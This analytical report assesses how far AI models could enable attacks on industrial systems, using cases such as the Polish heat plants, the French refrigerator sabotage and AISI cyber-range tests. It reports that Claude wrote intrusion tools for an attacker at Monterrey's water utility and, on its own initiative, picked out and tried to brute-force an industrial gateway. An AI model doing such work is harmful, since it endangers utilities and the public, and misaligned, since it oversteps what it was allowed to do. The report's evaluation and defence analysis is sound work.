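CERT Polska linked the campaign to a group known as Static Tundra, among other names. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* connects this group to Russia's security service, the FSB. It adds that other companies suspect Sandworm, which many hold responsible for the 2015 outage in Ukraine. Either group would have had years of practice, so the eleven days do not show how long a beginner would take.

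CERT Polska describes no use of AI at the smaller plant. According to The Hacker News (2026), however, a language model may have written the core of LazyWiper, a script that the attackers used on the manufacturing company in the same campaign. LazyWiper overwrites files with random data, and writing it requires no knowledge of any industrial process. If a model did write it, the attackers saved some effort on one of the simpler parts of the operation.

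### How much preparation the attacks took

| Attack | Access and preparation | Physical effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Years of work, knowledge of the plant's design, probably a test plant, infected contractors | Strain on centrifuges; number broken unclear | Thousands of spare centrifuges |
| Ukraine, 2015 | More than six months inside three companies; custom firmware | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours | Staff switched to manual operation |
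| Ukraine, 2016 | Malware with payloads for four industrial standards | Part of Kyiv without power for an hour | The attack on protective relays failed |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Malware for one make of safety controller | Plant shutdowns | The shutdowns exposed the malware |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Access to the utility's own control software | Power outage | No reported damage to equipment |
| FrostyGoop, Lviv, 2024 | Malware for a widely used protocol; access to heating controllers | Apartment blocks without heating | The company restored the heating |
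| Poland, 2025: wind and solar farms | Access to more than 30 substations; partly automated plan | Remote control lost | The farms kept generating |
| Poland, 2025: large heat plant | Long infiltration; stolen plant information | None | Security software blocked the wiper |
| Poland, 2025: smaller heat plant | Eleven days on the private network | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Operators reloaded saved programs |

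In the cases with a known timeline, the attackers usually spent months or years preparing before they caused any physical effect, but the length of the preparation does not predict the result. In Poland, the long infiltration of the large heat plant had no physical effect, while attackers stopped a turbine at the smaller one after a week of exploration. The wiper at the large plant had to run on computers with security software that could recognise an attack, whereas the controllers at the smaller plant accepted an instruction that engineers also use.

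A cruder attack may also need less than these months of preparation. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it, because the makers wanted Iran to blame unreliable machines. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered can avoid that cost. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers needed time to learn three control systems and coordinate attacks on three companies. Attacking a single company would have taken less study but caused a smaller outage.

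Even experienced teams failed to achieve some of their goals. The 2016 attackers could open breakers but failed to disable the relays. In Poland, the attackers could not connect to one type of motor drive at the smaller plant, which CERT Polska attributed to incomplete reconnaissance. Both failures came late in the attacks, when the attackers needed exact knowledge of the equipment. A model that makes plausible errors about such details would fail at the same stage, and unlike the attackers in Poland, it might have no way to check them.

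The known cases are a skewed sample. Investigators learn most about attacks that had a visible effect or left malware behind, and little about intruders who gave up. They may also miss quick attacks that look like faults. The smaller Polish plant reported its stoppage for information only, and the stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if there had been no attacks elsewhere that day.

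### What a model with a browser would have lacked

An agent that could only search, read pages and write text could have helped start several of these attacks. It could have found the lists of Ukrainian equipment and written a convincing e-mail to a utility's employee. In the 2015 attack, however, the e-mail carried malware that connected to the attackers' servers. The agent would have needed people to run those servers and to use the access the malware gave them over the next six months.

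The Polish case comes closest to something a browser could do, because the attackers used ordinary web pages to manage some of the devices on their route. One was the settings page of the controller with the factory password, but only devices on the private mobile network could open it, so a browser on the public internet could not have loaded it. The attackers had to pass their traffic through the wind farm's router to reach the page, and they then used an industrial protocol to communicate with the Siemens controllers, neither of which is possible with limited tool access.

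None of the other cases offers the agent an easier route. People had to carry Stuxnet into the plant. In the remaining cases, attackers worked from inside a utility's network or ran purpose-built malware there. What the agent lacks most is therefore access to the target's systems, and better knowledge of industrial equipment would not provide it.

### Whether attackers still need to tailor

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, argues that changes in industrial systems have made this history a less reliable guide. Head Topics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, a Japanese news report, covers the press briefing where he made the argument. Lee said that from the 1980s until about 2021, infrastructure differed between countries and between industries. A substation in Washington and one in Tokyo had different equipment and communicated differently, and power, water, oil and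 gas systems had little in common. Attackers who wanted to cause physical destruction therefore had to build every attack from scratch.

Lee's argument implies that attackers can now reuse more of their work. He did not quantify how similar systems have become, and his company sells protection for them. Lee's date for this change is also open to doubt, because Langner made much the same argument in 2013. Langner wrote that modern power stations, substations and chemical plants already used standard products from a handful of vendors in each industry, often in similar or identical configurations. Natanz was an exception because it was a unique plant with custom-made control software.

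Langner concluded from this that an engineer who knows one vendor's system thoroughly can apply most of that knowledge at any plant with the same product and version, as job advertisements show. He also concluded that attackers can use one method on many targets, which compensates for the lower precision of each attack. In his example, an attack on a single substation has little effect on a grid, while simultaneous attacks on many could set off a chain of failures. He expected specialists to package their methods into tools that less skilled people could use.

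Later events support part of this. Industroyer used protocols found in substations around the world, and FrostyGoop used one found in many industries. In Poland, the attackers used similar methods at more than 30 sites. CERT Polska found that the private mobile network's misconfiguration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad, so attackers could try the same route elsewhere. Attacks on exposed devices with factory passwords need even less study of the target.

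The same events also show that standard equipment gives an attacker only limited help. In 2016, the attackers failed to disable the relays, even though these were a standard Siemens product with a publicly known flaw. The 30 attacks on Polish wind and solar farms did not cause an outage, even together. They do not refute Langner's example, because the attackers disabled communications but never disconnected the farms from the grid. To cause a chain of failures, they would have had to interrupt enough power at the right places and times, which would have required knowing the grid as well as its devices.

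Similar equipment across plants therefore helps an attacker stop controllers more than it helps them break machines. Stopping a controller mainly requires knowledge of the product, which applies at every plant that uses it, but an attacker who wants to break a machine still needs to understand the process, and that knowledge transfers poorly between plants. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers stopped the process, and the operators restarted it after a short outage.

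The spread of standard products matters more for a language model than it did for the makers of Stuxnet, who had spies and a test plant. A model learns mainly from text, and manufacturers publish manuals for standard products. As more plants use the same product, a model can provide useful information about more of them.

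## Attacks on devices left open to the internet

An exposed device is industrial equipment that anyone can reach from the public internet. An attacker who finds one does not have to get through a utility's office network first, and may know very little about the site. Attacks on exposed devices are usually opportunistic: the attacker picks a type of equipment and tries the places that have left it open. In Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*, Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, points out that attackers can find any site that is visible, even if it isn't valuable.

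Some exposed devices have control pages that open in an ordinary browser. An agent with limited tool access can reach these devices more easily than any other equipment in critical infrastructure.

### Why equipment ends up online

Remote access saves staff from driving to distant sites. Small waterworks use it for their wells and tanks, and refrigeration engineers use it to fix faults in supermarkets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, shops in Europe have another reason to connect their fridges, because they must keep timestamped temperature records and install an alarm.

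Owners can use a firewall or a private connection to restrict the controls to staff and contractors, but someone has to set it up and maintain it. The security company Tenable, quoted in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), notes that small utilities typically have tight budgets and no dedicated security staff for operational technology (OT). Some run their plants through remote-access programs made for consumers, and others connect controllers directly to the internet.

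Weak passwords make the exposure worse. More than 70% of the water systems that the US Environmental Protection Agency had inspected since September 2023 broke basic federal security requirements, according to a May 2024 agency report cited by Nathan Hammer, who collected official records of such incidents in a newsletter. Some systems still used the factory password, shared one login among all staff, or had never closed former employees' accounts. The inspected systems may not be typical of the country's about 50,000 community water systems, most of which are small.

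It can also be unclear who should protect the equipment. Dominique Schelcher, head of the French supermarket group Coopérative U, said his stores don't buy from Danfoss, the Danish maker of many refrigeration controllers. Their refrigeration contractors supply the Danfoss system they use, according to IPinfo's *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has advised against connecting industrial systems directly to the internet since 2014, but it has no power to make supermarkets comply, according to Laurence's *Cyberattaque des frigos*.

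### How many devices are exposed

Scanning companies contact addresses across the internet and record the responses. In August 2024 one of them, Censys, reported 18,000 exposed devices that probably controlled industrial systems. It also found 430 exposed operator interfaces. Of these, 94 belonged to water or wastewater facilities, and anyone could operate about half of those 94 without logging in (IT Brew, *An ‘alarming’ find from Censys*, 2024). One appeared to be connected to a water tank and had buttons to start and stop the pumps.

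In a more detailed study published in 2025, Censys reported that it had found nearly 400 operator interfaces for American water facilities online in October 2024. Anyone with a browser could fully control 40 of them. After Censys warned the Environmental Protection Agency and the manufacturer, owners secured most of the interfaces, and by May 2025 fewer than 6% still allowed viewing or control without a password.

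The most recent counts concern refrigeration, because of the attack on French supermarkets in October 2026. Censys found 2,991 control panels for Danfoss refrigeration systems online on the day of the attack, 1,825 of them in France, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*. IPinfo, which also scans the internet, had counted 1,331 in France a few days earlier. The difference probably comes from how the two companies scan. Forescout, a security company, counted nearly 13,000 exposed refrigeration services of all makes in 99 countries, according to Global Security Mag's *Nearly 13,000 exposed refrigeration services raise cybersecurity concerns for hospitals*.

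Counts of exposed devices overstate how many an attacker could control, because some have strong passwords and some only display readings. Emily Austin, who led the Censys research in 2024, said that the danger depends on which controls the owner has put on the screen. A scan usually can't establish what would happen if someone used those controls, since a pump button may operate a town's only well or one of six pumps that take turns.

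A device's software version is an equally poor measure of the danger. IPinfo found that 85% of the exposed French panels ran software with known security flaws and only 195 had every available fix. Vincent Strubel, the director of ANSSI, later told the French Senate that the attackers had not used the flaws researchers had published. He blamed basic failings, including direct exposure to the internet and weak passwords. A fully updated controller with a weak password would therefore have been vulnerable to the same attack.

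Help Net Security reports that 44% of respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial operators named devices exposed to the internet as an initial entry route for attackers. That was up from 33% in 2025, the largest rise for any route. The survey also found that 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices.

Hoffman, who wrote the survey, argues that because of scanning with AI, operators can no longer assume that nobody will find an obscure device. The percentages support only the weaker claim that more operators now regard exposed devices as a way in. Censys and others were scanning the whole internet automatically years before language models could help, and an operator who sees a scan usually can't tell what kind of program sent it. Hoffman himself writes that the entry points are largely the same as the year before, and that attacks have changed in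 speed, scale and how well they escape notice.

### Oldsmar and the attacks of 2023 to 2025

In February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that someone had tried to poison the water of Oldsmar, a town of about 15,000 people. An operator at the treatment plant had seen the cursor move across his screen and raise the dose of lye, which reduces the water's acidity, to more than a hundred times the normal level. He reversed the change at once. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes, and that other checks would have caught the problem before then.

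The story became a standard example of a hacker nearly poisoning a town. But in 2023, Oldsmar's former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused it. Neither statement rules out an intruder, but warnings had described the intrusion as fact for two years. Investigators may still revise the first accounts of the 2026 attacks too, since those are much more recent.

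Later in 2023, hackers left the message in Aliquippa described earlier as a nuisance. They had taken over a controller at a booster station that pumps water to two townships, and the operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. The controller was made by Unitronics, an Israeli company, and the message called all Israeli-made equipment a legal target. According to a US advisory that Hammer cites, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, using the name CyberAv3ngers, compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. The controllers were on the public internet and still had their factory passwords, according to IT Brew.

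In January 2024 attackers guessed the password to a control screen that an outside vendor ran for the town of Muleshoe, Texas. A water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before staff switched to manual operation. Mandiant has linked the group behind the attack, the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, to Sandworm, the unit that many blame for the 2015 power outage in Ukraine. If the link is real, even people connected to a very capable team may choose an easy target.

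A dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, had a control panel that was accessible over the internet with a weak password. In April 2025 someone fully opened a valve there for about four hours, releasing roughly 500 extra litres a second, or about seven million litres in all. Nobody was hurt, and the riverbed could carry around forty times that flow. Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's domestic security service, blamed pro-Russian hackers that August.

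A 2024 attack on a Danish waterworks did more damage. The attackers changed the pump pressure, and pipes burst. In December 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service called the attack "destructive and disruptive" and attributed it to Z-Pentest, a pro-Russian group, according to CERT-EU, which monitors cyberattacks for the European Union's institutions. Worn pipes can break under pressure that the pumps can supply, so an attacker may cause this much damage without knowing the plant well.

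### The attacks of July 2026

The attacks on water systems in July 2026 affected far more places at once. *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that more than 30 systems were hit in Minnesota, and that the state's IT agency was still working out how many had lost any operations. Three cities besides Braham publicly described the effects. Plymouth lost cellular communication with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and ran them manually. The attack affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain, but both cities kept their services going, although Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency.

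Across the wider campaign, the attackers changed the network addresses of exposed controllers and set passwords on them, according to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’*. This left several utilities unable to monitor their equipment, and some of it shut down. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* lists pressure loss and flooding among the effects on water and wastewater utilities.

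CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported at the end of July that US authorities were investigating whether Iran was responsible for the Minnesota attacks. Four days before those attacks, US agencies had updated a warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers who targeted exposed controllers. Those hackers had falsified what operators saw and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, which is more dangerous than locking owners out because a fault can then develop unnoticed. Tenable considers the Minnesota attacks consistent with CyberAv3ngers' methods. Officials had not publicly connected the two campaigns, and the Minnesota agency could not say whether one attacker was behind all the incidents there.

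A small British power plant also went offline for four days in July. The Daily Telegraph and the Financial Times attributed the attack to hackers linked to Iran. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not formally blame anyone. ITPro describes the site as a gas generator. A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", and customers noticed nothing.

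Nobody has published how the attackers got in. The British plant may not have had an exposed device, since an intruder could also have entered through its office network or a supplier. The four days are also hard to interpret without more detail. They might include repairs, or the owner might have kept a healthy generator switched off while investigators examined its computers. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the British incident or any of the American water incidents to AI.

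### The French refrigerators

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers across France. They forced many units into defrost mode, which heats the cooling parts to melt ice, and some reached 50°C. ANSSI and other French agencies counted about 700 affected sites and at least 15 fires, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but the attackers also hit butchers' shops, a slaughterhouse and food factories. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026) reports an official estimate of tens of millions of euros in lost food.

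Amir Preminger, the chief technology officer of the industrial security company Claroty, told Infosecurity Magazine that he did not think the attack was sophisticated, but that somebody must have directed it towards causing a defrost, because nobody causes one by typing in a wrong number. A technician at a supermarket near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests that a program was making the changes.

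On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit tied to the Revolutionary Guards. According to the French report, the unit works through front groups, including CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the Aliquippa attack. The agencies based their conclusion on the servers used in the sabotage, similarities with the unit's earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi. Iran rejected the accusation as "baseless", according to WBJB's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). The French attribution is more specific than anything officials have published about the American or British attacks, though outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

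France also accused the same unit of attacking several small hydroelectric plants, with what ANSSI called "moderate effects". These effects might matter more than the spoiled food for judging the risk to power systems, but France has not described them further, so they can't be placed on the scale of harm.

Investigators have not shown that AI played a part in the attacks in France. The Israeli news site ynet reports that researchers found possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Anthropic's Claude, but no proof that the model carried out the attacks. The rapid changes near Bordeaux don't prove AI was involved, since an ordinary script can change settings that fast.

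In early November a second wave hit more than 100 establishments in Europe. Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026) lists the affected countries as Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Finland, Ireland, Estonia and the Netherlands. Cold rooms at three French blood banks also warmed up, and staff moved some of the blood to other storage. In that case, the attackers had compromised a company that supplied refrigeration equipment to the blood service. A blood bank that kept its own controllers off the internet could still have been vulnerable through such a supplier.

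Refrigerators also failed in at least six shops on US military bases in August. Pentagon investigators were treating the failures as a suspected cyberattack and considered Iran a suspect, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *French officials suspect Iran is behind refrigerator hacks, sources say*. The Pentagon had not publicly confirmed an attack.

Some intruders want these controllers for purposes other than sabotage. The security company SecurityScorecard found three refrigeration controllers in a group of nine internet addresses that were sending out e-mail in a coordinated way, probably spam. It found another in Namibia that was relaying internet traffic. The company had only low to medium confidence in its overall findings and did not link them to the sabotage. But hardly anyone monitors these controllers, and a spammer can use one for months without affecting the refrigeration.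 A break-in to an exposed device is therefore weak evidence that the intruder intends to damage anything.

### How small harms add up

A single weakness can cause a large loss if many owners share it. Suppose the French attack spoiled €30 million worth of food at 700 sites, an average of about €43,000 per site. A supermarket chain can absorb a loss of that size at one shop, and it might not have made the national news. But an attacker can reuse the method at every shop with the same weakness, with almost no extra work.

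When many sites are attacked at once, the harm can grow faster than the number of sites, even if the sites don't depend on one another. Owners who use the same refrigeration contractor all need help on the same morning. A town whose well has stopped can sometimes get water from a neighbouring town, but not if that town's well has stopped too. These effects make simultaneous attacks worse than the same number of attacks spread over a year, though nobody has measured how much worse in the 2026 cases.

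Failures on a power grid can combine, unlike failures at separate waterworks. The British plant was far too small to set off a wider outage. Published counts of exposed devices don't include how much generating capacity the devices control, so a thousand solar inverters on house roofs would count the same as a thousand controllers at power stations, despite the very different risks.

Large attacks also reduce the number of devices left to attack. Owners in France took so many Danfoss panels off the internet that the number exposed fell from 1,781 on the day after the attack to 537 two days later. Warnings before the attack had achieved much less. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (2026), a summary of IPinfo's findings, reports that 1,019 of the 1,331 exposed French panels had been at the same address for over six months. Outside France, the number of exposed panels fell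 much less after the attack, and the second wave hit mainly other countries. It's unclear whether the shops hit in that wave had stayed exposed since the first, but owners abroad had at least three weeks' warning.

### Which attacks needed only a browser

The table gives a judgement of whether an agent with limited tool access could in principle have caused the same outcome at one site, if the agent had been willing to try and its provider had not stopped it.

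| Case | Who is blamed | Possible with only a browser? | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldsmar, 2021 | Nobody; perhaps an employee's mistake | Unlikely; any intruder would have used a remote-desktop program | None |
| Unitronics controllers, 2023 | Group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Probably not; the attackers did not use a web page | Nuisance |
| Muleshoe, 2024 | Cyber Army of Russia Reborn | Perhaps, if the control screen opened in a browser | Nuisance |
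| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Pro-Russian hackers | Yes | Nuisance |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Iran suspected; no official attribution | Unknown; perhaps at some sites | Mostly nuisance or local interruption |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers, according to newspapers | Unknown | Local interruption |
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Yes, at some sites | Equipment damage |

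The Norwegian dam is the clearest case. Its panel was on the public internet with a weak password, and the attacker only had to open a valve and leave it open, without watching the process or adjusting anything. The outcome was harmless because of the river, which the agent would have had no influence over.

The agent would have had trouble at many sites in France. IPinfo found that the older Danfoss panels ran on Flash, a browser plug-in retired in 2020 that current browsers can't display. According to the French summary, 527 of the exposed panels belonged to controllers that Danfoss no longer supported, so an agent with an up-to-date browser might have seen only an empty page there. At the newer panels, a text-only tool might still have lost its login session.

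Working through a browser is slow, but an attacker could make up for this by running several copies of the agent at once. If an agent needed five minutes for each shop, it would take about 58 hours to get through 700 shops, far longer than one night. Ten copies could finish in under six hours. The obstacles would then be the cost of running the copies and the chance that the provider notices ten accounts targeting shop refrigerators in the same way.

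The fires put the French attack at the level of equipment damage, but the attackers probably could not choose where fires started. At least 15 of about 700 sites had a fire, and the rest mainly lost food. An agent that repeated the attack at a single shop would therefore most likely cause a local interruption. It might do more harm at a place that stores vaccines or blood, although staff at the French blood banks noticed the temperature rising in time to protect their stock.

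A person with a browser can do anything an agent can do through an exposed control page. Attackers don't need to scan the internet for these pages themselves, because some scanning companies let the public search their results. Groups with modest skills carried out several of these attacks without any known help from a model. Against this kind of target, a model helps an attacker more by doing work than by providing new access. It can read a manual in a language the attacker doesn't know, work out what an unfamiliar screen controls, and go on to the next site without a break.

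## From an office network to a control network

A utility that keeps its controllers off the public internet still has office computers that outsiders can reach. Its staff open e-mail attachments, visit websites and log in from home. An intruder who takes over one of their computers still has to get from the office network to the control network, which runs the plant.

### What an intruder has to get through

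Suppose an intruder controls a billing clerk's computer at a waterworks. From there, the intruder can contact the mail server, the customer database and perhaps dozens of other machines whose short names don't show what they do. The intruder has to work out which of them, if any, leads towards the pumps, find a connection that the firewall allows, and get past the login.

The connections that remain between the two networks may include a shared database of production figures, remote logins for contractors, and laptops that engineers carry between them. Some of these are more useful to an attacker than others. If the production figures leave the plant through a one-way gateway, an intruder can't send commands back through it. A remote login, however, can give an intruder the same screen that the operators use, as it did in Ukraine in 2015.

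User accounts can also connect the networks. Many organisations manage accounts and permissions with Active Directory, a Microsoft product. If the office and the plant share one directory, an intruder who becomes its administrator can create an account for the plant. If the plant has its own directory, the intruder needs another way to get an account there.

A gateway that collects data from many controllers can give an intruder access to all of them at once. Help Net Security reports that in laboratory tests by the consulting company Booz Allen, one such gateway had open, logged-in connections to fourteen industrial devices.

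### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 someone broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in late February and brought in Dragos to study the Monterrey intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The files include many of the attacker's own tools, so they give direct evidence of methods that investigators often have to infer from the damage.

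The utility was one victim of a wider campaign to steal government data and civilian records. Dragos's *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11 government organisations as victims besides the utility, while Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) gives nine government entities. Dragos could not identify the attacker, found no overlap with any group it tracks, and saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems or had set out to attack one.

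Claude, Anthropic's model, did most of the technical work. It planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and revised the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote structured summaries in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and moving from one computer to another. Claude revised it during the intrusion when parts of it failed. A separate program for controlling the compromised computers went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. Dragos found that the techniques in these tools were already public.

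The attacker then told Claude to gather information across the utility's internal network. Claude found a server running vNode, software that passes data between control and office systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. The page opened only from inside the network. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment, but it recognised the server as a route towards the plant and rated it a valuable target.

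A single password protected the page. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, made lists that combined default passwords with ones specific to the utility, and tried them in a large automated attack. None of them worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control network.

Accounts of the case differ on how much Claude did on its own initiative. Dragos says Claude recognised the gateway and analysed its login independently. Help Net Security adds that Claude attacked the gateway after being told to. Both can be true, because recognising an industrial system without prompting is a separate step from deciding to attack it.

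An agent with limited tools could not have carried out this attempt, because a browser on the public internet could not have opened the vNode page. Claude ran its scripts from inside a network that the attacker had already entered. With only text, it could still have read the manufacturer's documentation, explained what vNode was, and written the scripts for a person to run.

### What AI added in Monterrey

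Dragos concludes that AI shortened the search for the plant. Claude identified the gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network, and Dragos believes this normally takes a person considerably longer. Many more intruders know how to attack office networks than industrial ones, and more of these intruders may try to attack industrial systems if a model identifies them. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water sector's centre for sharing security information, makes the same argument.

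How much time Claude saved is uncertain, because nobody gave a human intruder the same network for comparison. An intruder who wondered about the server could have looked up the product's name in a search engine. But an intruder looking for personal records might never have wondered about it, and Claude probably made the most difference in that case.

Dragos also concludes that the models added no new industrial capability. Guessing the password to a web page is an ordinary office-network technique, and the attempt failed at the first barrier protecting the plant. Even the right password might not have been enough to stop a pump, because operators can set up such a platform to display readings without accepting commands.

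Help Net Security goes further, arguing that attacks on industrial machinery have been rare because few people have the necessary knowledge, and that an AI model supplies it by recognising a gateway and explaining why it matters. But one of its own examples suggests that an attacker needs to know more than that. An intruder at an Israeli food producer forced open valves in the refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The intruder had to understand refrigeration, and in Monterrey Claude showed no comparable understanding of waterworks.

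Dragos' two conclusions are compatible, since the number of attacks can rise without any attack becoming more capable. Suppose models direct 100 data thieves a year, each to a different industrial gateway, and two of those gateways still have a factory password. Two intruders who would otherwise have stolen only customer records now have a way into a plant, although neither knows how to run one.

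Dragos, which sells products for monitoring control networks, advises utilities to watch theirs for intruders and not to rely on prevention alone. In Monterrey, a well-chosen password was enough to block the one route that Claude tried. Monitoring would matter more at a utility where a password guess succeeds.

### Planning an attack from supplied information

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, including water treatment and electricity distribution. The researchers described to each model the target, the attacker's initial access, the available actions and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence that would reach the goal, and the researchers checked in a simulator whether the plan would have worked.

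According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the study ran 16,980 tests: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at complete plans, and 576 simulated runs. Three of the ten models produced working plans in about 90% of attempts, and none of the other seven exceeded about 36%. Frenos did not name the models, and press accounts disagree about which kinds of model did best.

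Some of the failed plans left out necessary steps. Others relied on privileges the attacker did not have, such as an administrator's account that no earlier step had obtained. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* points out that a competent person could catch such mistakes. A beginner might follow the plan until it failed, possibly after triggering an alarm.

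Key4biz also explains that Frenos measured coverage separately from consistency. Coverage is the share of attack routes for which a model produced a working plan at least once, and consistency is the share of all its attempts that worked. If a model tries one route ten times and succeeds once, it has covered the route but has a consistency of 10%. An attacker who can test plans on a copy of the plant can discard the nine that fail. Without a copy, the attacker can't tell which plan will work, so consistency matters more.

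An agent with limited tools could do this kind of planning as well as one with more tools, because the model only receives and returns text. The difficulty is getting the information that Frenos supplied, much of which an attacker would normally have to collect inside the utility's network. The results therefore suggest how much a model could help an intruder who is already inside, but not whether it could find a real target and break into it.

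Infobae reports that Harry Thomas, Frenos' chief technology officer, thinks the models would have done better with more advanced software around them than the study's fairly simple set-up, but the study did not test this. Frenos benefits commercially from a study in which AI plans attacks well, because it helps advertise both the danger and the company's product. Frenos sells industrial operators a security platform that, according to *Assess Prioritize Defend OT*, uses an AI agent and a digital copy of the customer's network to work out which weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

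### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can both plan an attack and carry it out. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks with weaknesses that experts arranged into a chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, is an office network with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, also has an industrial part, which the model has to reach through ordinary IT systems.

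AISI first ran both ranges with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the IT part, so AISI did not treat the failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

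AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. The improvement came without a new model release, so a test of one version can soon be out of date.

Ten attempts give only a rough measure of reliability. A model that succeeds in three of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results are also too few to show that Cooling Tower is harder than The Last Ones for the newer version, although the early version's failure on Cooling Tower suggests it was harder for that version.

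The test conditions favoured the models. AISI told them to attack, gave them a starting point inside the network, and let them use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). The networks had no defensive software and no defenders watching for intruders, and the models weren't penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI expected the models to do better with more tokens, so the results probably understate what they could do in these networks, though real networks are often harder to attack.

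The lack of defenders matters especially for a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, because in a simulation it can fail and start again until it succeeds. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be about 83%. At a real utility, the first failure might lead staff to close the account or disconnect the office from the plant, and the remaining attempts would no longer be independent. Unexpected network traffic can also disrupt industrial equipment, so a model that explores a control network carelessly could stop a process by accident and reveal itself before reaching its goal.

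Cooling Tower also includes, by design, a route to the industrial part. A real waterworks might have no such route, and then even a model that completed every attempt on the range could not reach the industrial part.

AISI's shorter tests suggest that models are quickly getting better at ordinary IT attacks, the weakness that held back the early version on Cooling Tower. AISI estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length models could manage had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every attempt, and experts estimated that each would take a person at least eight hours. Six tasks are a small sample, and because each involved weaknesses in a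 self-contained system, they don't measure a model's ability to get from an office network to a plant's control network.

### A better-protected office network

In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a harder range with no deliberately planted attack route. It simulates a company with separate directories for its corporate, management and research networks. The company also has automated security software, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for its most powerful accounts. The models had to gain administrative control of the research network. Going by AISI's descriptions, the range has no industrial part.

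Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they finished, and an older one failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs for the two that succeeded.

| Range | Model | Completed the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
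| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (office and industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Never |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

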